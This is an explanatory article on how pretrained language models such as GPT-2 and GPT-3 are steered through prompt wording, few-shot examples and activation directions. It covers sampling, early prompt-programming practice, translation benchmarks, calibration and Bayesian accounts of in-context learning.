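# Steering pretrained language models through prompt prefixes and latent directions

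## What a pretrained language model does with a prompt

Steering a pretrained language model means getting a particular kind of text from it without further training, usually by choosing the words it continues. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict how a document continues from any point, a phase called pretraining. After pretraining alone, the model has no built-in command for translating or summarising, so someone who wants a translation has to write the opening of a document in which a translation would naturally come next. Around 2020 people described this as steering the model into a useful region of its latent (hidden) space, a phrase that conflates a claim about probabilities with a claim about geometry.

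OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 would produce something like a summary if "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") followed an article. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could do so many tasks from a prompt alone that its users began to speak of prompt programming, which meant choosing a task by wording the prompt. OpenAI then gave a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, extra training to follow instructions, and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that it was now the default model in the company's API. Today's chat assistants have had instruction training too.

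### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text that a model predicts are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, describe a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, in which frequent strings have a token of their own and infrequent ones break up into smaller pieces. For each token in a text the model computes a probability given all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these:

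p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that define it, to increase this product for the documents in the collection. Min, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, write the goal as a sum of logarithms, which is equivalent. Whether a continuation is true or helpful affects that sum only to the extent that the original documents were true and helpful.

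A pretrained language model writes one token at a time. The text it starts from is the prefix, and the text it adds is the completion. The word "prompt" ordinarily means a prefix that somebody has written for a purpose. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a short program picks one, and that token becomes part of the prefix for the next step (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*, lecture slides on a standard textbook). An accidental choice early in a completion therefore affects everything after it.

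How the program picks is a separate matter from what the network has learned. The network gives each token w a score u(w), and a setting called temperature, T, turns scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u(w)/T) / Σ exp(u(w′)/T), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that only three tokens could follow the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The figures are illustrative.

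| Next token | The text it would begin | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | "Why is grass green?", in a list of children's questions | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Because | "Because air scatters blue light more than red", in a science column | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| By | "By" and a name, under the title of a picture book | 2% | 10% | 19% |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 shift probability toward unlikely tokens. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note that sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. A common remedy is to drop the least likely tokens before picking. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches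 a chosen share, such as 90%. The slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show three continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding yields "the capital of France", nucleus sampling yields a remark about the city's stunning architecture, and sampling from the full distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel".

None of these settings changes the order of the candidates. In the table, a lower temperature makes the model more likely to continue with a second question and less likely to answer. Someone who wants an answer has to change the prefix, for example by putting "A reader writes to our science editor" before the question and "Answer:" after it. Radford and colleagues did something similar when they tested GPT-2 on questions about a document. Their prefix contained the document and the conversation so far, and ended with "A:". GPT-2 matched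 or beat three of four older systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 example questions.

### Why a question may bring more questions

Real models behave as the first row of the table describes. In an example from OpenAI's 2022 announcement, GPT-3 was given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced a list of further requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at the company, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues the request as though it came from a random webpage. A bare request on a webpage may well be part of a list of exercises, in which case another exercise would follow.

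In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. Such variation is expected when completions are sampled from a probability distribution, since one sample may continue the prompt as an exam question and another as a helpful reply. They also warn that bare questions understate GPT-3's ability, because no prefix had set up a question-and-answer format. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation,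 and a poor completion may be due only to a failure of elicitation.

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. An instruction-following model is a base model that has been trained further to answer requests as an assistant. Post-training is the general term for all training after pretraining, such as training on demonstrations written by people. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. People still confuse base models with instruction-following ones. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user of one of Meta's Llama 3 models posted their code for asking it questions under the heading *The model repeats the question/answer multiple times in the output*. A reply from Meta's side explained that this was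 a base model, which only predicts the next tokens, and that to get answers the user should use the "Instruct" version, the same model tuned for that purpose.

### Prompts with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task, though it may contain an instruction or a hint. A few-shot prompt contains a small number of solved examples, followed by the case the user wants solved. Neither changes the model's parameters. Early usage was looser. Radford and colleagues described all their GPT-2 tests as zero-shot because they had not trained the model for any of the tasks, although the prefix for translation contained pairs of English and French sentences.

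*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) gives a clear early demonstration of how a few characters can change a model's output. It tested GPT-2 on summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the test was zero-shot in the present sense, with no example summaries in the prompt. Each article was followed by "TL;DR:", GPT-2 wrote 100 tokens, and the first three sentences were used as the summary. The summaries were scored with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with the hint and 15.0 without it. The hint clearly changed what kind of text the model wrote, but it did much less for the quality of the summaries. Three sentences drawn at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's summaries often focused on the later parts of the article and confused details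 such as how many cars were in a crash.

Including examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's scores on many tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, compares prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. On CoQA, the reading test also used for GPT-2, the score rose from 81.5 to 84.0 to 85.0.

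Researchers disagree about what the examples in a prompt contribute. The usual term is in-context learning, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as learning from the demonstrations how to solve new problems. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for task location, the view that the examples often point GPT-3 to a task it already learned in pretraining rather than teaching it a new one. A rising score is compatible with either account. For TriviaQA, though, the learning account seems implausible if it means learning facts, because the answer to one trivia question seldom contains the answer to the next. The examples more plausibly show what sort of answer should follow.

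### Two meanings of "a region of latent space"

In statistics a latent variable is a property that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. The task, genre and author of a text are latent variables in this sense. If z stands for such a property, the probability of a completion is an average over its possible values:

p(completion | prefix) = Σ p(z | prefix) × p(completion | prefix, z), summed over z

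For the question about the sky, z could be "list of children's questions", "science column" or "picture book". A line about a science editor makes "science column" more probable, which makes an answer more likely. Radford and colleagues described a version of this idea when they wrote that a general system should model p(output | input, task), and that the task could be part of the text. Reynolds and McDonell extended it to authors. They argued that a completion comes from the distribution over ways that *any* person might continue the prompt, so the model resembles a superposition of authors more than a single one. On this reading, steering a model into a region of latent space means making some values of z very probable, such as that the text is a translation and its author is careful. This is a claim about probabilities, so it would hold for any system with the same output probabilities,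 regardless of what the system computed internally.

The other reading of a prompt concerns the numbers the model computes. GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token use information from the tokens before it. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation, so each activation is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Changing the prefix changes the activations of the tokens after it, and in this sense a prompt literally moves the model's state.

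Researchers who study the inside of models usually use "latent space" to mean the space of activations. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, for example, examines the hypothesis that properties such as truth or honesty correspond to directions in this space. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, depends on such directions existing. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) uses "latent" in the same sense. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the machine-learning researcher François Chollet describes a prompt more pictorially, as a query to a database of "vector programs", functions that map points in the latent space to other points in it.

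The equation does not guarantee that the two readings match, with each value of z having its own neighbourhood among the activations. Two prefixes could both make a translation nearly certain and still produce activations that are far apart. The activations for careful and careless authors could also form two clusters even if the output hardly depended on which cluster the model was in. Whether the readings match is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between properties, layers and models.

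In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ran six models on the same texts or images after different prompts. For instance, they paired 1,920 short stories with a question about the topic and then with a question about the emotion. The activations became grouped more by the property the prompt asked about, so after the emotion question, stories with the same emotion tended to lie closer together. The change was slight in the early layers and grew with depth. Much of it consisted of shifting, rotating and evenly resizing the whole set of activations. When they applied such a change artificially at a single layer, the model's output moved toward what the other prompt would have produced. The statistical and geometric descriptions therefore agree fairly well for tasks that a prompt names outright. These datasets covered style, emotion, scene content and number,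 which are all easier to label than the care an author took.

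## How early GPT-3 users chose a task by wording the prompt

By June 2020 OpenAI was letting outside testers use GPT-3 through an API, an online service that takes text and returns a completion. Testers could change only the prompt and a few sampling settings. They could not yet fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples.

Most of what early users learned about prompting GPT-3 circulated on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell, who tried to organize this knowledge in 2021, credited the writer Gwern Branwen with the fullest survey of what GPT-3 could do. Branwen compared prompting the model to teaching a trick to a superintelligent cat, because it sometimes performed a task perfectly and at other times did something else.

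### Writing the start of the answer

Branwen's basic advice was to imagine that someone had already written the text you want and ask how it would begin. For a simple summary of a difficult passage, the prompt could be "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" followed by the passage. This sentence describes a situation in which a simple explanation usually comes next, without commanding the model to write one.

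He also suggested imagining that the prompt had arrived by email from a stranger, with no other context, and asking whether the recipient would take it for a joke or spam. GPT-3 has no more context than the recipient does. If it responds to a question about how many eyes a horse has with a knock-knock joke, the prompt doesn't make the genre clear and needs rewording.

Sometimes describing the wanted text was not enough, and the user also had to write its beginning. When Branwen prompted GPT-3 for literary parodies, it would start one and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. GPT-3 finished that parody and then produced dozens more, each paired with the work it parodied.

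Irrelevant detail in a prompt does harm for a related reason. Branwen borrowed a rule from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other's remarks to be true, informative and relevant. Writers rarely mention something for no reason, even in fiction, so the completion is likely to take up a stray detail in the prompt. Adding many keywords had helped steer GPT-2 toward a topic, but with GPT-3 it seemed to work less well or to make the completions worse.

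The API could report the probability of each token as well as the text, which helped users investigate why a prompt had failed. Branwen used these probabilities to see whether GPT-3 assigned the prompt itself a low probability, at which word a completion had gone wrong, and how close the right answer had come to being chosen. In one test, he gave GPT-3 solved examples of a parity problem, where the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd. The two answers stayed at almost exactly 50% each however many examples he added. A few sampled answers would have looked like a mix of successes and failures, but the probabilities showed that the examples were having no effect.

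### Naming, showing and staging a task

The simplest of Reynolds and McDonell's methods is direct specification, in which the user names a task in the prompt and relies on the model already being able to do it. Their examples range from the single word "translate" to "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it". The task can also be named implicitly. For example, a prompt with "French:" and a French sentence, followed by "English:" on a new line, implies that a translation should come next.

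Some tasks have no name, but a prompt can show them through examples. One of the pair later made up a language called Roish, in which every word ends in "ro", so that "models" becomes "modelsro". The prompt shows the rule with an English sentence and its Roish version, then gives a new English sentence and stops after the label "Roish:". This method, called demonstration or few-shot prompting, also suits answers that have to follow an unusual format. However, GPT-3 may find unintended patterns in the examples. When the same writer used real search results as examples for generating fake ones, GPT-3 put a Wikipedia page at the top even for searches that no Wikipedia title would match. A prompt without examples produced more realistic variety in the results.

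Reynolds and McDonell recommended expressing a request with many conditions through a proxy, a familiar character or situation that already implies them. For example, a user might want GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. They warned that a prompt listing these wishes could produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps correcting the other and grows more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same wishes, and GPT-3 should follow them for longer. A user could also ask GPT-3 to answer a moral question as Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of spelling out a set of values, though either would bring biases that the user may not want. Reynolds and McDonell based this advice on practical experience and did not measure its effect.

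Early GPT-3 users also thought of prompting as a way to make unwanted continuations unlikely, and these continuations are easy to overlook. In one example, the prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by one French sentence. GPT-3's most common mistake is to add a second French sentence, which is reasonable because the passage to translate could be longer than one sentence. A line break after the French helps. So does the wording "Translate this French sentence", which limits the passage to one sentence. Quotation marks around the French also help, although a French passage may contain quotation marks of its own. The most reliable fix is to end the prompt with the label "English:", because hardly any document would continue in French after that. In the latent-variable formula, each change lowers the probability of the kinds of document in which more French comes next.

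Story prompts can also produce the wrong kind of text. In *GPT-3*, Arram Sabeti (2020) gave the model a title and an author's name under a line introducing a short story, and tried four versions of that line. In 4 of 24 attempts, GPT-3 wrote something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice, both of which may well appear under a title in print.

Prompt writers sometimes went further and disguised the task. To get GPT-3 to sort a list of numbers, one of the Reynolds and McDonell pair wrote the prompt as code in Python, a programming language, because a Python sorting command applied to a list should be followed by the sorted list. In these sorting tests, adding solved examples after a description of the task made GPT-3 less accurate, and more examples made it worse. Later tests have been less favourable to the code format. A user who repeated the exercise with lists of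 ten numbers on davinci-002, a newer base model from OpenAI, got about 60% right with both the Python prompt and a plain one, and about 25% with 32 examples and no code. On Mixtral 8x7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, the same user found no meaningful difference between the three. Other researchers compared code-style and ordinary prompts on three GPT models, over tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and with few exceptions found no consistent advantage for code.

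### Prompts that write prompts

Writing a good prompt for every new question takes time, so Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 do part of the writing. They called a reusable opening of this kind a metaprompt. After a question, the fragment "This problem asks us to" leads the model to restate the problem and then to describe a way of solving it. Its own words become part of the prefix for the answer. They expected this to help with reasoning, because a question that demands an immediate verdict gives the model a single pass through its layers in which to find one. (The phrase "Let's think step by step", which became famous later, relies on the same idea.)

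Longer working makes it harder for a scoring program to locate the model's final answer. To find it, the program again used token probabilities. After each new token, it checked the probability GPT-3 assigned to the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase and took the model's next words as its answer.

One of their metaprompts is a short story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 fills in the person's name, and the narrator then asks that person the question. Asked why the sky is blue, GPT-3 named the astronomer Carl Sagan and wrote a sound explanation in his voice of how air scatters light. For a question about keeping artificial general intelligence aligned with human aims, it named Elon Musk, and the narrator expressed surprise.

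The same story did badly when the question was to find f(f(3)), given f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 picked the mathematician John von Neumann, who stared silently at the narrator each time the question was asked. The prompt had set up a story, and a character in a story can plausibly stay silent. A plainer metaprompt, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", produced clear working but the wrong answer, 27. The correct answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. Reynolds and McDonell printed the 27 in their paper as a demonstration, and nobody pointed out the mistake for months.

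### The French-to-English experiment

Their numerical evidence comes from one task, translating French into English. *MT Weekly GPT 3* (2020), a blog post on machine translation, called GPT-3's ability to do this surprising because 93% of the words in its training data were English. The other languages together still came to about 21 billion words.

The experiment used BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, a program computes pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in the human version. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the human version contains it. The score combines the four shares:

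BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human version, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human version and c is the length of the output. Suppose the human translator wrote "The committee approved the plan on Monday" and the machine wrote "The committee accepted the plan on Monday". Six of the seven single words match, as do four of the six word pairs, two of the five three-word sequences and one of the four four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 49, though few readers would object to the translation. A quite usable translation can therefore score in the thirties. In practice, the program pools the counts over a whole test set, and the score is mainly useful for comparing systems on the same sentences.

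Reynolds and McDonell tested two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. OpenAI had not disclosed their sizes, so the parameter counts in the table are inferences. The "bare colon" prompt uses the labels "French:" and "English:". The "master translator" prompt introduces a French phrase and ends with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage (6.7 billion?) | Curie (13 billion?) |
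|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's prompt with ten. With one example, the colon prompt's score fell to 27.6, and with ten it rose back to 33.4. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 had treated the single example as part of a continuing narrative, so content from the example appeared in the next translation.

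The Babbage results give Reynolds and McDonell less support. The colon prompt without examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of OpenAI's prompt with ten examples, and only the master translator prompt scored higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples are also the highest in the table for both models. Reynolds and McDonell could not test 64 examples themselves because of API limits. When they reran OpenAI's one-example prompt, it scored seven to ten points below the published figures, perhaps because the API had changed or because they did not know every setting. It is therefore unclear how 64 examples would have compared with the colon prompt under equal conditions.

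Reynolds and McDonell had a plausible explanation for the poor scores of OpenAI's prompt without examples. In many of the failures, GPT-3 wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. BLEU does not distinguish a bad translation from no translation. If non-attempts match nothing in the human version, and all outputs are of similar length, the score falls in proportion to the share of non-attempts. On those assumptions, a model that would score 33.3 if it always translated would score 18.7 if it translated only 56% of the sentences, so non-attempts could in principle account for the whole gap on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that tests report scores with and without such failures, but they did not count the failures in their own tests.

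The experiment covers one language pair and three prompt formats. The paper also says that similar changes improved most of OpenAI's weakest zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but it gives no scores for those. Some readers took the paper to mean that prompts without examples are always better, a reading that one of its two authors later firmly rejected. The table establishes that OpenAI's zero-shot score was a poor guide to how well these models could translate, but leaves open whether examples teach a task or help to locate one.

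### The hidden help in choosing a prompt

A prompt with no solved examples can still depend heavily on labelled data. Suppose a researcher writes twenty prompts, tries each on 500 questions with known answers, and reports the best one as a zero-shot result. The researcher used those 500 answers to choose the prompt, even though the model never saw them. Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho raised this objection in 2021. Developers normally keep a set of labelled examples for tuning a system's settings. *Ask Me in a Different Way* explains, in its summary of their work, that the format of the prompt is one of those settings. Perez and his colleagues tested GPT-style models under a stricter condition, which they called true few-shot learning, and found that the models' celebrated few-shot results may depend on well-engineered prompts.

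Part of the problem is luck. If twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 69% on a 100-question test by chance. Testing the winner on new questions corrects for this. But when some prompts really are better, the labels also help to find them, and someone with only five labelled examples would not have that help. One machine-learning practitioner complained that few-shot prompting saves the few days it takes to prepare training data but then takes time to search for a prompt, generally for worse results.

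Using extra labelled examples to choose a prompt counts heavily against the claim that GPT-3 can pick up a task from five examples, because the true number was higher. It matters much less for the claim that the ability was already in the model. A choice among twenty prompts conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the labels, far too little to hold any French vocabulary. If the chosen prompt yields good translations of new sentences, the knowledge of French must have come from pretraining.

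Users can also choose prompts without extra labelled data. Reordering the same examples can greatly change accuracy, even in the largest models of the time, and an order that suits one model may not suit another. Researchers who documented this had the model generate artificial test questions, then picked orders using statistics of how the model spread its answers over the possible labels. This gave GPT-family models a 13% relative improvement across eleven text-classification tasks.

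### Correcting a lean toward one answer

The order of the examples in a prompt matters partly because the examples bias the model toward certain answers. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh illustrate the choice of order with film reviews. "Subpar acting" is labelled negative, "Beautiful film" is labelled positive, and the model has to label "Amazing". The slides show the two examples in both orders. A person would give the same answer either way, but GPT-3 often did not. Synced (2021) reported on research by Tony Zhao and colleagues into how unstable GPT-3's accuracy was when the examples, their order or their format changed. The researchers found that much of the instability arose because GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often among the examples and the label nearest the end.

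Their remedy, calibration, measures the lean and divides it out. The user keeps the prompt as it is but replaces the review with something empty of content, such as "N/A". Whatever preference the model now shows must come from the prompt and from the model's general habits. For each label y, the corrected score is

q(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. Take a prompt whose examples are mostly positive. The model might give "positive" 70% for "N/A" and 60% for the actual review. Uncorrected, the answer is positive. But 0.6/0.7 is about 0.86, while for "negative" 0.4/0.3 is about 1.33, and after rescaling "negative" wins with 61%. The review had made the model less inclined to answer "positive" than it was with no review at all.

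Calibration needs no labelled data, so the objection about hidden help does not apply to the correction itself. In this simple form, it works only when the possible answers are known in advance, as in classification. It cannot help if the model assigns the same probabilities to good and bad reviews. Branwen concluded from its success that any accuracy it recovers must come from information already in GPT-3's probabilities, since the correction adds no information about the review.

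### When a failure shows that a model cannot do something

Branwen's best-known maxim generalises this: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sabeti similarly wrote in July 2020 that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Two results supported this view. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance with OpenAI's prompt but above 70% with better prompts. The AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had looked for questions GPT-3 would fail by testing them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

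The maxim seems to protect any claim of ability from refutation, because however many prompts fail, a defender can say that the right one hasn't been found yet. In an online argument about GPT-3's mistakes, one critic objected to treating a wrong answer as a reason to keep adjusting the question until GPT-3 gets it right. The answers to the adjusted questions had themselves shown that GPT-3 was unreliable.

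A correct answer is good evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge only if guessing is unlikely to produce it and the same prompt keeps working on new questions. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will get it right for at least one of ten wordings 99.9% of the time. A prompt can also give away the answer, just as questioners unconsciously cued Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

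Branwen did treat some failures as meaningful. He listed four usual causes of failure: too little room for context, a poor prompt, unlucky sampling, and the way the tokeniser splits text. (Arithmetic improved greatly when users put commas in long numbers, which made the tokens more regular.) He would consider that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out. Used this way, the maxim still allows each failure to count as some evidence that the model lacks an ability. If a model is as likely as not to have an ability, and each serious attempt would reveal it 30% of the time, ten independent failures lower the probability that it has the ability to about 3%. Ten prompts by one person are hardly independent, so the real drop would be smaller. A result like the parity test is stronger evidence, because the probabilities in that test did not change at all.

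Another participant in those online discussions suggested recording separately whether anyone can get a model to show an ability and how much effort that takes. This seems the most useful answer to the dispute, because people need the first record to find out what GPT-3 learned in pretraining and the second to decide whether to rely on it.

Failure on a task after fine-tuning does not settle whether a model lacks the ability, because the wording of the input still affects the results. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, to play chess got much better moves with some ways of writing out the game so far than with others. A poor result after fine-tuning on one format therefore did not show how well the model could play in another.

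## The prompt as evidence about where a text comes from

A base model's training text includes recipes, contracts, homework, fan fiction and arguments between strangers, mostly without labels. To predict how a document continues, the model has to use the text so far as evidence about what kind of document it is. "Simmer for ten minutes" is a likely continuation in a recipe and a very unlikely one in a contract. A prompt is the same kind of evidence, and the completion is a guess at what the source of such a text would write next.

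The latent-variable formula for the question about the sky applies here too. With x for the prefix, y for a completion and c for whatever matters about the source, it reads

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x), summed over every possible c

Here p(y | x, c) is the probability that source c would continue the prefix with y, and p(c | x) is the probability that the prefix comes from that source. Many writers shorten the first term to p(y | c), which is exact only if c already includes everything in the prefix that matters for the completion. Bayes' rule adds where p(c | x) comes from:

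p(c | x) = p(x | c) × p(c) / p(x)

The prior, p(c), is the share of the training text that comes from source c, and p(x | c) is how likely that source is to produce the prefix x. Dividing by p(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 across sources. A source therefore gets more weight if it is common or if it is unusually likely to produce the prefix.

Pretraining pushes the model's output toward this sum because the training score is highest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true ones for the mixture. No part of the network has to compute the sum explicitly, and nobody gives the network a list of sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls this amortized inference, meaning that the model learns a computationally demanding inference rule once, in pretraining, and reuses it on every prompt. The model also inherits the assumptions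 of its pretraining mixture, so it can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but fragile on unfamiliar ones.

### Careful and careless sources

An invented example shows how much a prefix could change accuracy. Suppose careful sources wrote 10% of the training text and answer factual questions correctly 90% of the time, while the other sources are right 50% of the time. With no useful prefix, the expected accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%.

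Adding a prefix that a careful source is 20 times as likely to write as a careless one raises the odds that the source is careful from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. Expected accuracy rises to 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 78%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger prefixes.

| How much likelier a careful source is to write the prefix | Probability that the source is careful | Expected accuracy |
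|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 10% | 54% |
| 2 times | 18% | 57% |
| 20 times | 69% | 78% |
| 200 times | 96% | 88% |

Only the ratio matters. A promise that the answer is correct may do little if careless writers make the same promise nearly as often. Accuracy also cannot pass 90%, however strong the prefix, because no source in the mixture does better than that. (Experiments have to settle how large the ratio is for real prefixes.)

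These figures are for sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, the prefix matters most where careless sources share a popular mistake. For example, if careful sources get a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time and careless sources only 10%, the right answer might have a probability of 18% without the prefix, so greedy decoding gives the wrong one. With the prefix, that probability rises to about 65%, and greedy decoding gives the right answer.

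### A proof for an idealised model

Prompts with solved examples are a puzzle for this account because they look unlike most documents. After a line saying that Albert Einstein was German, another saying that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". But biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and seldom from a nationality to another person's name. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain assumptions, a predictor can identify the task despite these unnatural transitions.

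They assume that each pretraining document has one latent concept, θ, which corresponds to c. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. They also assume that the language model matches the resulting distribution of documents exactly. All the examples in a prompt come from a single concept, θ*, which also occurred in pretraining. The examples are divided by a separator, such as a line break, that is not much more likely under one concept than another. The prompt must be possible under θ*, even if it is improbable.

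After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by exp(n × r(θ)), where

r(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

If r(θ) converges to a negative number, the weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.7, for instance, each example halves the weight, and ten examples reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value. The θ* term then dominates the sum over concepts, so the model's answer matches the one θ* gives.

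Whether r(θ) is negative depends on how the evidence for θ* over θ within each example compares with the misleading evidence from the joins between examples. Xie and colleagues measure each token's evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two concepts' probabilities for that token. The theorem requires that, for every wrong concept, the evidence summed over the tokens of one example exceed a fixed bound on the misleading evidence from the joins. If this holds, the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, and every token counts toward it, including those in the inputs. A wrong concept that fails the condition must predict nearly the same tokens as θ*, so confusing the two adds little error. Under some further assumptions, the extra error falls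 roughly in proportion to 1/k for examples of k tokens.

They also built a small artificial dataset to test the theory, with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Small transformers trained on it became more accurate when the prompts contained more and longer examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer and 85% for a 16-layer one. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, reached 96%.

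Some variations on the dataset removed the ability to learn from examples. Examples did not help a transformer that had seen only one concept in pretraining, since pretraining had never required it to infer a concept, or one trained on random sequences. The most informative variation used prompts from five concepts that were absent from pretraining, and the transformer failed on these too.

The artificial models also shared some of GPT-3's oddities. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one version of the dataset, accuracy fell with a few examples and recovered with more, perhaps because the prompt's odd structure interferes at first. The "bare colon" translation prompt had behaved similarly on Curie, where one example lowered the score and ten restored it. These parallels make the explanation more plausible for real models, but real web pages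 are not generated by a hidden Markov model. The proof shows that inferring a concept would be enough to produce in-context learning, but GPT-3 may do something else as well.

### Random labels

In the artificial dataset, prompts could only locate concepts that the model already had. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had instead described GPT-3 in terms of "meta-learning", with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning, which runs within a single prompt, as the inner loop. Branwen read GPT-3 the same way and found its learning at run time eerie, since the raw model picked up many tasks from examples or instructions without fine-tuning. Reynolds and McDonell replied that a few translated sentences cannot convey the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, so the examples must mostly direct the model to knowledge it already has.

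The Bayesian formula is compatible with both views. Updating on the prompt amounts to task location if c ranges over a short list of familiar tasks, and to what a statistician would ordinarily call learning if c ranges over every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs. Branwen himself described meta-learning as amortized Bayesian inference. The dispute is therefore about how wide a range of rules a model can pick up from a prompt, which is an empirical question.

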